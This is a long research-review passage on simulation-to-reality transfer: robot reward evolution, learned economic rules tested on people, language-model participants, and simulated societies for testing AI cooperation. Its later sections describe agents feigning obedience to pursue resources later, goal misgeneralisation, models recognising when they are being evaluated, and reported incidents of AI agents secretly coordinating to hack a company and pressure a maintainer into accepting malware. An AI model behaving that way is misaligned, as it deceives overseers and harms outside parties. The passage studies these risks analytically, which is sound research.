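Another way to avoid simulator errors is to evolve rewards directly on robots. Uchibe and Doya (2008) did this in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, using three Cyber Rodents in a 6 by 5 metre field with many battery packs and four obstacles.

The reward had two parts. Fixed extrinsic rewards covered collisions, recharging and mating. The intrinsic rewards, for seeing batteries and other robots, evolved as the robots exchanged genotypes. Each robot tried to collect as much intrinsic reward as it could within constraints set by the extrinsic rewards.

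In the setting described in most detail, all three robots had learned within about 130 minutes to forage well enough to keep themselves running. The evolved intrinsic rewards led the robots to approach batteries and one another.

Much of the robots' useful behaviour depended on the fixed part of the reward. Without the constraints it imposed, the robots just wandered around, and Uchibe and Doya concede that maximising the intrinsic reward alone would be meaningless to an experimenter. Evolution on real hardware removes doubts about the simulator, but the designers still influence the result.

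### Measuring whether a simulator predicts reality

Testing the best solution from a simulator on a robot gives one pair of scores. To find out whether the simulator ranks rewards correctly, an experimenter has to test several rewards in both places, including some that look mediocre in simulation. If reward $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, the usual summary is the correlation coefficient

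$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average scores. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and about 0 if the simulated scores are no guide to the real ones.

Suppose an experimenter has five reward functions for battery-seeking robots. A simulated robot and a real robot each learn from scratch with each function, and each robot's score is the percentage of attempts in which it captures a battery after training.

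| Reward | Simulated score | Real score | Simulated rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 40 | 35 | 5 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.66. The simulator puts three of the ten pairs of rewards in the wrong order (A against B, C and D), so Kendall's tau is 0.4. An experimenter who trusted the simulator would choose A and do 25 percentage points worse than with B.

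Reward A might encourage robots to charge at batteries at full speed. This works in the simulator because the jaw still latches on, but a real jaw bounces off. Evolution is good at finding such simulator errors, and researchers call the resulting drop in performance on real robots the reality gap. Without A, the correlation would be 0.995. A simulator can be an excellent guide to most rewards and still fail on the one a search would pick, because a search selects high simulated scores even when they come from simulator errors.

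The correlation also depends on which rewards the experimenter includes. Adding a sixth reward that scores 0 both in simulation and on the robots raises it from 0.66 to 0.91, though the simulator is no better at choosing between A and B. The loss from choosing the reward that scored best in simulation, here 25 points, is less easily distorted by such additions and closer to what an experimenter needs to know.

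A high correlation doesn't mean the simulated scores are accurate either. If every real score were exactly 30 points below the simulated one, $r$ would be 1. Researchers could still use that simulator to choose a reward, but its scores would be far too high to judge whether the robot was ready to use.

With only five rewards, the correlation of 0.66 is a very rough estimate, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.53 to 0.97. The real scores are uncertain too. If each came from 20 attempts, B would have beaten A by 15 captures to 10, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 19% of the time if the two were equally good. With reward transfer, the experimenter also has to repeat the learning, since one unlucky training run may make a robot do badly.

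In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) applied this measure to robots navigating to a point in a room. They scanned a real laboratory to build a virtual copy of it, then ran nine trained models in both. At first the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, mainly because the simulator let robots slide along walls they hit, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

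The low first figure shows that a simulator can look realistic and still be almost useless for ranking methods. The improved figure came after tuning, so it still needs a held-out test with new models or another room. Both figures also come from finished policies. A simulator that ranks policies well might still rank rewards badly, because a robot that learns on real hardware can correct some of the errors that a copied policy would repeat.

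### When there is no real trial to compare

An experimenter with one Cyber Rodent could test five rewards in a few weeks, but a simulated ecology usually has no real counterpart in which to test them. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated a population whose members inherit their reward functions with mutations, and found that positive rewards for food evolved. A biologist would expect this, but it is only one point of agreement, and calculating a correlation requires a set of matched scores. To get them, someone would have to give several real populations different reward functions and record how each fared over many generations, which is impossible because nobody can set an animal's rewards in this way.

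An economy presents a similar problem. A modeller can run a simulated economy a thousand times with different priorities for its firms, but nobody can rerun the real one. Comparing countries gives more cases, but countries differ in so many ways that one country's success is poor evidence about the effect of any single difference, including its firms' priorities.

A biologist can still check parts of the simulation by measuring how much food a real animal finds in an hour, or how its behaviour changes when food becomes scarce, and comparing the results with the model's. These checks can reveal a bad simulator, as the sliding robots did. But a model that passes them all can still predict the wrong long-run outcome, because small errors in foraging or breeding can add up over generations.

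A colony of robots would be a useful intermediate case. An experimenter could test several sets of rewards both in a colony like Uchibe and Doya's and in a simulation of it, then compare how long the robots stayed charged and how often they mated. This would measure how well the simulator predicts the success of a whole robot population. The result would apply to real animals only if the simulator's errors about robots resembled its errors about animals, and there is little reason to expect that.

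## Allocation rules learned on simulated players and tried on people

Experimenters can pay people to play a small economic game under several rules and compare the results with a simulation, which they can't do with a whole economy. In three projects of this kind, a program learned an allocation rule, such as a tax or a way of sharing out a fund, by trying it on simulated players, and the researchers then tried the rule on people. These studies directly test whether a result from a simulated population holds for humans. However, the rules change what people earn for their actions, not their inner reward functions, so the studies can't show that reward updating of Bailey's kind would work in people.

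The two rules trained on imitations of real players beat their rivals when tested on people. The one trained on self-interested simulated workers did about as well as its best rival on the measure it was trained for. The human data may not explain this difference, because the projects differ in many other ways.

### A tax trained on self-interested workers

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, simulated four workers who gather wood and stone on a grid, trade them, and build houses for coins. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker learns, without any human data, to maximise its own utility, which rises with coins (by less for each extra coin) and falls with labour.

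A second learner, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every tax period, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner's objective multiplies equality by total output:

$$\text{score} = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right)\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of coins worker $i$ ends with, $N$ is the number of workers, and $G$ is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. If four workers end with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, $G$ is 0.25 and the score is about 67. If a tax leaves each of them with 20 coins, the score is 80. The planner's score is higher in the second case, despite a fifth less output, because of how the researchers chose to weigh equality against output.

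The baselines were no tax, the 2018 US federal rates, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that sets rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly they respond to tax. In simulation, the learned tax scored 16% higher than Saez's formula, which was the best of the three baselines. Compared with no tax, the learned tax raised equality by 47% and cut output by 11%.

Zheng and colleagues then recruited people in the US through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Groups of four played under all four tax policies in random order. The first batch had 58 participants and the second had 57.

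| Measure | Result for the learned tax |
|---|---|
| Equality times output (first batch) | Significantly better than no tax, similar to Saez's formula and the US rates |
| Welfare weighted towards the poorest (second batch) | Significantly better than all three baselines |

The 16% advantage over Saez's formula did not appear among people. This doesn't clearly show that the advantage failed to transfer, because participants played under a different tax from the one that produced it. The planner in the simulation could change its rates every period, while people faced one fixed schedule that Zheng and colleagues had picked from several learned ones. They describe that schedule's simulated performance only as competitive with Saez's formula, so there may have been little advantage to transfer.

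The result on weighted welfare is more favorable to the learned tax, but the planner was not trained on that measure. The weights are inversely proportional to final wealth. In the example with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the poorest worker would get 48% of the weight and the richest 12%.

Zheng and colleagues also changed the game for human players. They removed trading because they couldn't find an interface that people could use well enough. In simulation, part of the learned tax's advantage over Saez's formula had come from trade, since the most skilled worker bought more materials from the others under the learned tax. People also produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.

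Some participants blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading partly explains this. Workers who can't sell wood to builders have less reason to let them prosper and may gain more by keeping the wood from them.

They also left out 14 of the 125 episodes because total output was below 1,000 coins, explaining that some participants had lost their connection or weren't moving. But a tax that discouraged work could also reduce output, so this filter might hide some of a bad tax's effects.

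In the journal version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report a 12% simulated gain over Saez's formula in one four-worker world, and say their conclusions are not meant for real economies. They argue that it is reasonable to assume workers are rational because taxation involves high stakes and repeated decisions. A five-minute game for a few dollars has much lower stakes, so people's odd behaviour in it is weak evidence about how taxpayers would behave.

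### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler game that people and simulated players could play in the same form. In each of ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them. One "head" player receives 10 coins every round, and the other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 each.

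The simulated players were neural networks trained to predict what a person would contribute next, using data from about 4,000 pilot participants. The researchers modelled voting separately. In the pilot data, the best predictor of a vote was a player's total payout divided by the coins they received each round. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are these totals under rules A and B, a simulated player votes for A with probability

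$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(p_A - p_B)}}$$

A player whose total for the whole game is one round's worth of coins higher under rule A than under rule B therefore votes for A about 80% of the time. The learned rule was trained to win as many of these votes as possible.

Suppose the head player receives 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three each receive 4 and contribute all 4. The 17 contributed coins grow to 27.2. The table shows how each of the three baselines would divide them, and how real people voted between that baseline and the learned rule after playing under both.

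| Baseline | Payout to head | Payout to each other player | Human votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| Libertarian (in proportion to coins contributed) | 8.0 | 6.4 | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Liberal egalitarian (in proportion to the share of one's coins contributed) | 3.9 | 7.8 | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |

(The preprint gives 2,508 participants for these comparisons, which seems to leave out the 776 who voted on the first baseline.)

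The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. When the other players received only 2 coins each, the learned rule won 47% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not a reliable difference. Before the human trial, a tournament among simulated players had identified the liberal egalitarian rule as the strongest baseline. It was also the strongest baseline in the human votes, so the simulation correctly predicted the ranking of the rivals as well as the winner.

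In another experiment, 61 former players trained for about an hour as referees, earning £2 for each vote they won. A new group of 244 people played once under a human referee and once under the learned rule, and 63% preferred the learned rule. The referees were less responsive than the learned rule to how much players had contributed.

### Replacing the human data

Koster and colleagues trained a second rule in the same way, but with "rational" simulated players that adjusted their contributions to increase their own return. Of 736 new participants who played under both rules, 57% preferred the one trained on imitations of people. The rule trained on rational players paid mainly the three players with fewer coins, who could outvote the head player. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone.

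This is the best evidence from the three projects that human data improves transfer, because the game, the objective and the training method stayed the same. Both rules also used the voting formula derived from people, so the experiment isolates the effect of modelling contributions.

But when all four players received 10 coins, the two rules performed almost identically, and the one trained on human data won 48% of votes. The benefit of training on human data therefore depends on the situation, and probably also on the kind of rational player it is compared with. The rational players here started from a random level of generosity and took small steps towards a higher immediate return. A simulated head player that planned several rounds ahead might have withdrawn sooner, and a rule trained on such players might have treated the head player better.

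### A shared resource that can run out

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues studied a fund that players could exhaust. It starts with 200 units. Each round, a rule allocates some or all of it to four players, who decide how much to keep and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the fund cannot exceed 200 units. If the players receive the whole fund, they can keep up to about 29% of it each round without shrinking it, since $1 - 1/1.4 \approx 0.29$.

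The learned rule's objective was the total amount players kept. The researchers again trained it on neural networks that imitated people, using 537 earlier games. They chose four versions of these networks, partly for their accuracy and partly because they did well under hand-written rules and badly under a random one.

The first experiment had 640 new participants, with 40 groups of four under each rule. The baselines offered everyone an equal share, offered shares in proportion to what each player had just returned, or mixed the two.

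| Rule | Lasted 40 rounds with at least one active player | Lasted 40 rounds with all four active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | 65% | About 36% |

Under the learned rule, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best baseline by that measure. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The gain in keeping everyone in the game was much smaller, because the mixed rule did this in 30% of games.

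Koster and colleagues say the simulated players behaved almost exactly like real ones. They support this with plots in which the simulated and human results overlap for earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the fund lasted. Agreement on all four is more convincing than agreement on earnings alone, but these measures describe whole games, so individual simulated players could still differ from real ones in ways that cancel out.

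A stronger test came from a rule the simulated players had not seen in training. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the study, describe how they studied the learned rule and wrote a simpler one with a similar effect:

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

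Here $R$ is the size of the fund, $e_i$ is the offer to player $i$, and $c_i$ is what that player returned in the previous round. A player who returned nothing is offered 50 units when the fund is full, about 15 when it holds 190, and less than 0.1 when it holds 150. The rule therefore shuts these players out while the fund is low and lets them back in once the fund has almost recovered.

The simulation predicted that this rule would do about as well as the learned one. In a trial with 40 new groups per rule, people kept more under both rules than under the proportional rule, and the two did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the simulation could predict the effect of a new rule, at least one built from the same components as the rules the simulated players were trained on.

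In a later test with 80 groups under each rule, people earned more under a retrained version of the learned rule than under the simple rule, but the learned rule also produced more inequality. Participants still preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The less popular rule therefore did better on total earnings, the researchers' chosen measure of success.

However, the two groups had received different instructions. People under the simple rule read how it worked, while people under the learned rule read only that it aimed to let everyone make as much money as possible. Some of the preference may therefore be for the explanation rather than the rule itself. Giving both groups equally vague instructions would show how much of the preference comes from the explanation.

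### Why the three projects can't settle the question

| | AI Economist | Democratic AI | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated players | Learned to maximise their own utility | Imitated people | Imitated people |
| Objective | Equality times output | Votes | Total amount kept |
| Same game for people? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Participants | 58 and 57 in two batches | 4,776 in the first three experiments | 4,952 in the final dataset |
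| Human result on that objective | Similar to the best baseline | Won overall against all three baselines | Beat all three baselines |

The last row is consistent with the idea that human data improves transfer, but there are several other possible explanations. People in the AI Economist trial played a modified game under a tax that no longer adapted. The trial also had far fewer participants, so a real advantage over Saez's formula could easily have gone undetected. The baselines also differed in quality. Saez's formula is a serious proposal for setting taxes, and the researchers fitted it to incomes in their simulation, whereas dividing a shared fund equally is known to encourage people to let others pay.

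The shared-resource study doesn't help separate these explanations, because it had no learned rule trained on self-interested players. An experimenter could fairly easily train one rule on imitations of people and another on self-interested players, then test both on new groups in the same game. Repeating this in the building game, with a trading interface that people could use, would show whether the benefit of human data extends beyond games with a single decision per round.

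Any of the three teams could also measure how well simulated scores correlate with real ones, as Kadian and colleagues did for robots, but they would need to test many more rules on people than the few they tried.

### Participants built from language models

Collecting thousands of human games for every new rule is slow and expensive. Large language models are trained on a huge amount of human writing, so researchers have tried describing an experiment to a model and treating its answers as a participant's.

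A model can give realistic answers and still be useless for choosing a rule. Suppose people contribute 5 coins on average under an old rule and 7 under a new one.

| | Old rule | New rule | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Model B | 8 | 10 | +2 |

Model A matches people perfectly under the old rule but misses the effect of switching to the new one. Model B gets the average under each rule wrong but the difference between them right, so it would be the better guide to whether to switch. The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns against assuming that a model that matches people as Model A does can also predict the effect of a change.

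The most favourable recent evidence covers effects as well as averages. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* cites a large 2025 replication in which Cui, Li and Zhou gave language models 156 published experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced about three quarters of the main effects, but the effects tended to be larger than in people, and the models often showed an effect where the original study had found none.

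These errors would matter a great deal in a search for the best rule, because the search would favour rules whose benefits the model overestimates or wrongly predicts, just as evolution favours rewards that exploit a robot simulator's errors. The original studies were also already published, so a model may have been trained on reports of some of them. Its training data could not include results for a rule that a program has just invented.

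Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. When they made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of questions, the models' answers differed notably from people's. This happened even with CENTAUR, which was fine-tuned on human responses from psychology experiments. Fitting a model to human data therefore does not guarantee that it will respond to a change as people do.

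A new allocation rule can be this kind of change. "The fund is shared equally" and "the fund is shared according to contributions" are similar sentences, but they give a selfish player opposite incentives. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking language models against human responses in every new application.

Researchers can make such checks part of the estimate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulations of this kind, cites a method called prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, it estimates an average human response as

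$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

The first term averages the model's predictions $f$ for a large number $N$ of people described to it. The second corrects that average using the actual responses $y_i$ of a small number $n$ of real participants. If the model predicts an average contribution of 6.2 coins for 10,000 people, but overestimates the contributions of 200 real participants by 1.2 coins on average, the corrected estimate is 5.0 coins.

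The correction works only if the 200 participants resemble the larger group and play under the rule being tested. A correction measured under the old rule may be wrong for the new one, as it would be for Model A. The method can reduce the number of people an experimenter needs, but each new rule must still be tested on some people.

### What a short paid game leaves untested

In simulation, the shared fund lasted an average of 271 rounds under the learned rule, against 105 under the proportional one. People played only 40 rounds, so the human trial tested only the early part of that prediction. In a further experiment, 80 groups each played three shorter games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under a learned rule and fell under the proportional one. This result makes it less likely that the benefit depended on people being new to the game, but the whole experiment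 took well under an hour.

A longer trial might also give people time to find weaknesses in a rule. The AI Economist's simulated workers learned to lower their taxes by alternating between periods of high and low income. They had hundreds of millions of training steps to discover this, while people had a few five-minute episodes. A tax that works on beginners could do worse once some of them work out how to avoid it and tell the others.

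Koster and colleagues didn't let participants in the shared-resource game talk to one another, make agreements or vote to exclude someone, because they wanted to see whether the allocation rule alone could sustain cooperation. In earlier experiments they cite, communication and voting also helped groups cooperate. A community that already uses these methods might gain little from the learned rule, or might stop relying on its own agreements once a program allocates the resource.

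Small stakes may change behaviour too. Participants in Democratic AI could earn up to £8, and those in the AI Economist trial earned about $11 on average. Someone who accepts a rule that costs them a pound may still fight one that costs them a month's rent. Participants also knew that the rule would stop affecting them when the game ended, so a vote to play four more rounds under it is weak evidence that they would choose to live under it.

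The new participants were unfamiliar agents in Melting Pot's sense, because the rules had not been trained on their games. But they came from the same kind of online workforce as the people the networks imitated, and the participants in Democratic AI all came from the UK and the US. Testing the rules elsewhere would show whether the networks had learned how people in general behave or how one group of paid volunteers behaves. Other teams should run some of those tests, because the field is small. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on learned economic rules, and its authors include people who worked on each of the three projects.

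## Simulated societies as tests of how an AI will treat people

The researchers who learned allocation rules on simulated players could safely try them on people, because a bad rule cost each participant a few pounds at most. A powerful AI system with bad goals could do much more harm. Some AI researchers therefore want to first give a population of simulated agents a reward function meant to produce care or cooperation, and discard the function if the agents exploit or neglect one another.

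Testing an AI in a simulated society can expose a bad reward function, but passing the test is only weak evidence that the AI will treat people well. An agent that cares about people, one that cares only about agents like itself, and one that responds to a label in the simulation may all behave the same way until they meet a human.

### The case for simulated societies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made an early argument on this subject in *Shaping safer goals*, a series of posts he describes as speculative brainstorming. In one, *Multi-agent safety* (2020), he imagines developers training many agents in a rich simulated world and rewarding them for something simple, such as gathering food. To gather more, the agents might learn to form coalitions or invent ways to communicate, though neither is rewarded directly.

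Ngo expects the agents' core motivations to form during this long period and to survive a short course of training for a real job. Suppose an agent has learned to amass resources, and its developers then train it to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. It could give up its old goal, or it could work out that appearing obedient now will let it amass more later. Ngo thinks the agent is more likely to work this out, because that takes only one more inference, whereas giving up the goal means removing something that training has reinforced many times.

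He therefore proposes shaping the agents' motivations inside the simulation. Humans or their avatars would give instructions, and agents would receive large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want. If humans only tell a forager to gather berries, an obedient forager and a greedy one behave identically, but an instruction to leave a full bush alone would distinguish them.

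This is a way of training agents, and Ngo acknowledges that it works only if obedience carries over from the simulation to real tasks. One reader objected that the agents might obey only because it helped them survive and gather resources, just like the agent running the company. Ngo agreed that the concern was real, but replied that the instructions could begin much earlier in training and could conflict with the agents' other motives. Another reader pointed out that if agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them could benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The others would then learn to trust only instructions in the exact format that humans had used.

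In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell (2022) proposes turning alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, into a set of measurable tests in simulated worlds. Developers could then improve altruistic designs through repeated trials without risking harm outside the simulation.

The researcher Steven Byrnes is more cautious. In the discussion under his post *Reward Function Design* (2025), a reader asked whether developers could search for good reward functions in multi-agent simulations. Byrnes agreed that a good reward function may have parameters that developers can set only by trial and error. Human drives vary in strength, for example, and he thinks people at either extreme of almost any drive end up with serious psychological problems. But he argued that theory has to come first, because a search is useless if every reward function it can reach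 leads to a dangerous AI. RULE had the same limit on a smaller scale, since it could adjust only the components Bailey had included.

Simulated societies can also reveal problems that appear only in groups, and this advantage doesn't depend on finding the right reward function. *agi multi agent alignment simulation* (2026) cites an argument by Carichon and colleagues that individually well-aligned agents can develop harmful behaviour together, and that no test of a single agent would detect it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson draws a similar conclusion from real cases.

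### The Alignment League Benchmark

Softmax, a research laboratory that studies how agents learn to share goals, built a suite of team games to measure how well an agent works with others. *The alignment league benchmark* describes the first game, Cogs vs Clips, in which agents called Cogs can succeed only as a team. They can communicate only by moving and by displaying symbols such as a heart, so they have to infer what their teammates are trying to do.

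In the version that Softmax's *CoGames* documents, the Cogs capture and defend junctions on a map against automated opponents called the Clips. Miners gather resources, Aligners capture neutral junctions, and Scramblers disrupt enemy ones, and no role can succeed alone. At every step, the agents receive a reward proportional to the territory they control.

The benchmark forms teams at random from a population of submitted policies. It then compares teams that include a candidate policy with teams drawn only from the rest of the pool:

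$$\text{VORP} = \bar{S}_{\text{with candidate}} - \bar{S}_{\text{pool only}}$$

VORP stands for "value over replacement policy", and each $\bar{S}$ is an average team score. Suppose a team of only copies of one policy scores 60, while teams from the pool average 40. If teams that include the policy average 35, its VORP is −5. A test with copies alone would have missed that the policy depends on habits its copies share and other teammates don't.

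VORP measures how much an agent helps its team, but not why. An agent with no concern for its teammates would still help them if that raised the shared score. An excellent miner could also earn a high VORP while coordinating badly. The game also rewards agents for taking territory from opponents, so an agent could do very well by being loyal to its team and hostile to everyone else.

Softmax planned to include human participants but retired the original software before doing so. *cogames* (2026), the notice that replaced it, directs users to a successor called Coworld. Softmax now runs leagues in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate, and claims, without giving measurements, that the skills agents learn there carry over to the real world. The old leaderboard compared policies only with one another, so it can't support this claim either.

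The new leagues could supply better evidence. An experimenter could place the same agent in teams of people and teams of programs, without telling it which were which, and compare how much each kind of team benefited. Even then, the result would apply only to people who had chosen to play a game with it.

### Bounded needs and shared food

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) introduces nine small grid environments that test whether agents can avoid greed. Most reward functions in reinforcement learning treat more as better, but an animal needs only a certain amount of food and suffers if it eats too much. Six of the environments test restraint or balance.

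| Environment | What a good agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Food Homeostasis | Eat enough without overeating |
| Food Sustainability | Eat slowly enough for the food to grow back |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis | Meet both needs, since food can't replace water |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold | Collect gold without neglecting either need |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold-Silver | Meet both needs and collect both metals |
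| Food Sharing | Let another agent use the only food tile |

In the environment with both metals, each extra coin of one kind adds less to the score than the last. If the score for each metal were the square root of the number of coins of that metal, 16 gold coins would be worth 4, while 8 gold and 8 silver would be worth about 5.7. An agent that kept collecting whichever metal was closer could therefore do worse than one that collected both.

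In Food Sharing, an agent gains a cooperation score only when the other agent eats, so stepping aside while the other is on the far side of the grid earns nothing. The experimenters can include this score in the reward or hide it from the agents and use it only as a success measure. If the score is part of the reward, an agent that shares may just be collecting points. If agents share when the score is hidden, that is better evidence that the rest of the reward function produces the sharing.

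Pihlakas and Pyykkö ran two kinds of agent for 1,000 episodes of 400 steps each. One acted at random and the other followed handwritten rules, which gave rough lower and upper bounds for the scores. Neither agent learned, so these results don't test a reward function.

In later experiments, *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on simplified text versions of similar tasks. The models often began well, then ignored the limits on a need or concentrated on one objective and neglected another. This is a good reason to run such tests for a long time, though today's strongest models are newer and may do better.

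Long tests can miss rare failures, and Pihlakas and Pyykkö warn that even one failure across many runs could mean considerable risk in long-term use. If an agent shares food in all of 1,000 independent episodes, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper limit), which would produce about 30 failures in 10,000 further episodes. The calculation also assumes that later episodes resemble the tested ones. The benchmark uses different layouts for training and testing, which checks whether an agent can share food on a new map, but the recipient is still another simulated agent.

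### One success, several goals

The main objection to these tests concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, one that had matched the intended goal only in training. The objection has five steps:

1. In the simulation, the beings that an agent is supposed to care about are other agents, and an explicit label often identifies them.
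2. Developers judge the agent by what it does in the simulation.
3. Several different goals lead to the same behaviour there.
4. Those goals lead to different behaviour among humans, who aren't simulated agents and carry no label.
5. Success in the simulation therefore gives no reason to favour the intended goal over the others.

Bailey's Ents illustrate the first step because their vision labels every object, so they never have to work out whether something is alive. Suppose a developer trains similar agents to help one another. The table lists three goals they might learn and what each would lead them to do.

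| The agent meets | Cares about people | Cares about agents like itself | Follows the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled agent from its own population | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A labelled agent of a very different kind | Helps | Ignores it | Helps |
| A statue that carries the label by mistake | Ignores it | Ignores it | Helps |
| A human with no label | Helps | Ignores them | Ignores them |

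In the first column, the agent treats other simulated agents as people too. If the three goals are equally likely at the start, a thousand perfect episodes with agents from its own population leave the probability of each at one third. All three goals predict the same behaviour in those episodes, so one episode with the statue would be more useful.

The fourth step is the least certain, because concern for one kind of being can extend to others. Byrnes says he would refuse to destroy a planet of distant aliens in exchange for a small treat, even if nobody would ever know. Yet he thinks human compassion develops with the help of circuits that detect human faces, voices and touch. If people can extend their concern to beings without these human features, an AI might extend its concern from simulated agents to humans.

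His explanation makes this less reassuring. He suggests that the brain updates its model of other people mainly when they are physically present. The model stays active in their absence, but experience can't retrain it then, so people don't gradually learn that they could benefit from harming absent friends. An ordinary reinforcement learner updates all the time. Even if it began by treating humans as it had treated simulated agents, it could learn to stop as soon as stopping brought more reward.

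Byrnes raises the possibility that an AI could feel compassion for other AIs and be indifferent to humans. This possibility matters most if developers move a finished agent out of the simulation. If they move only the reward function and train a new agent among people, that agent can learn about humans directly, as the Cyber Rodents learned about real batteries. But the simulator could give the reward function exact information about which objects were agents and whether each was hungry or injured. Outside the simulation, the reward would depend on a detector that might miss some people, or on signs of wellbeing that someone could fake.

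### Following a bad partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned the wrong lesson from a helpful partner. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from one episode to the next. During training, its partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and collected penalties, although it could observe them as they arrived.

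Throughout training, following the partner had meant visiting the right spheres, so a perfect training score couldn't show which of the two the agent had learned. The agent was still good at moving around and keeping up, which makes this kind of failure dangerous, since a less capable agent would have done less harm. The example proves that such failures can happen, but we can't use it to estimate how often an agent trained to care for others would go wrong.

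In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) have since reported a partial remedy. They trained agents in grid worlds where the intended goal and a substitute goal usually called for the same actions. Varying the worlds at random still produced agents with the wrong goal. Choosing worlds where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result worked more reliably, though not perfectly.

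Suppose only one episode in 1,000 includes a bad partner, and the agent loses its whole reward of 1 by following that partner. The average loss is 0.001, so training does little to correct the mistake. A method that looks for the worst case finds the loss of 1 and gives the agent many more bad partners to practise with.

Anderson describes more recent evidence from real incidents, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents coordinated while pressuring an open-source maintainer to accept malware. He warns that groups of agents often lack safety properties their members have individually, and that many copies of a system may become misaligned at once.

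These incidents show that AI agents can work together while acting against people outside the group. A score that measured only teamwork would have counted this coordination in the agents' favour. The incidents don't test whether care learned in a simulated society carries over to people.

### Recognising a test

A capable system may notice that it is in a test and behave better as a result. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing. Newer models may be better at this, and a grid full of apples would be easier to recognise as a test than most of those transcripts.

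A system that recognises a test won't necessarily exploit it, but some rewards could encourage it to. Byrnes argues that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for stealing is a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a forager gains 1 from each theft and loses 3 if someone sees it, so it benefits only from thefts that nobody sees. In a simulation where the program detects every theft, an honest forager and a cautious thief behave identically. The experimenter can tell them apart only by giving them chances to steal when they believe nobody will see.

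*a way to make solving alignment 10 000 times easier* proposes a simulated world that contains no information about the real one, where the AI believes nobody outside is watching or judging it. This might work for an agent that learns everything inside the simulation. A language model has already read about humans, computers and AI tests, so it would be much harder to keep ignorant.

Removing all information about reality from a simulated world also removes information about humans, so the agent can't learn to recognise or care about them in particular. Adding realistic humans would make the test more relevant, but would also give a capable agent more clues about the world outside the simulation.

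### Varying the labels, looking inside and rejecting designs

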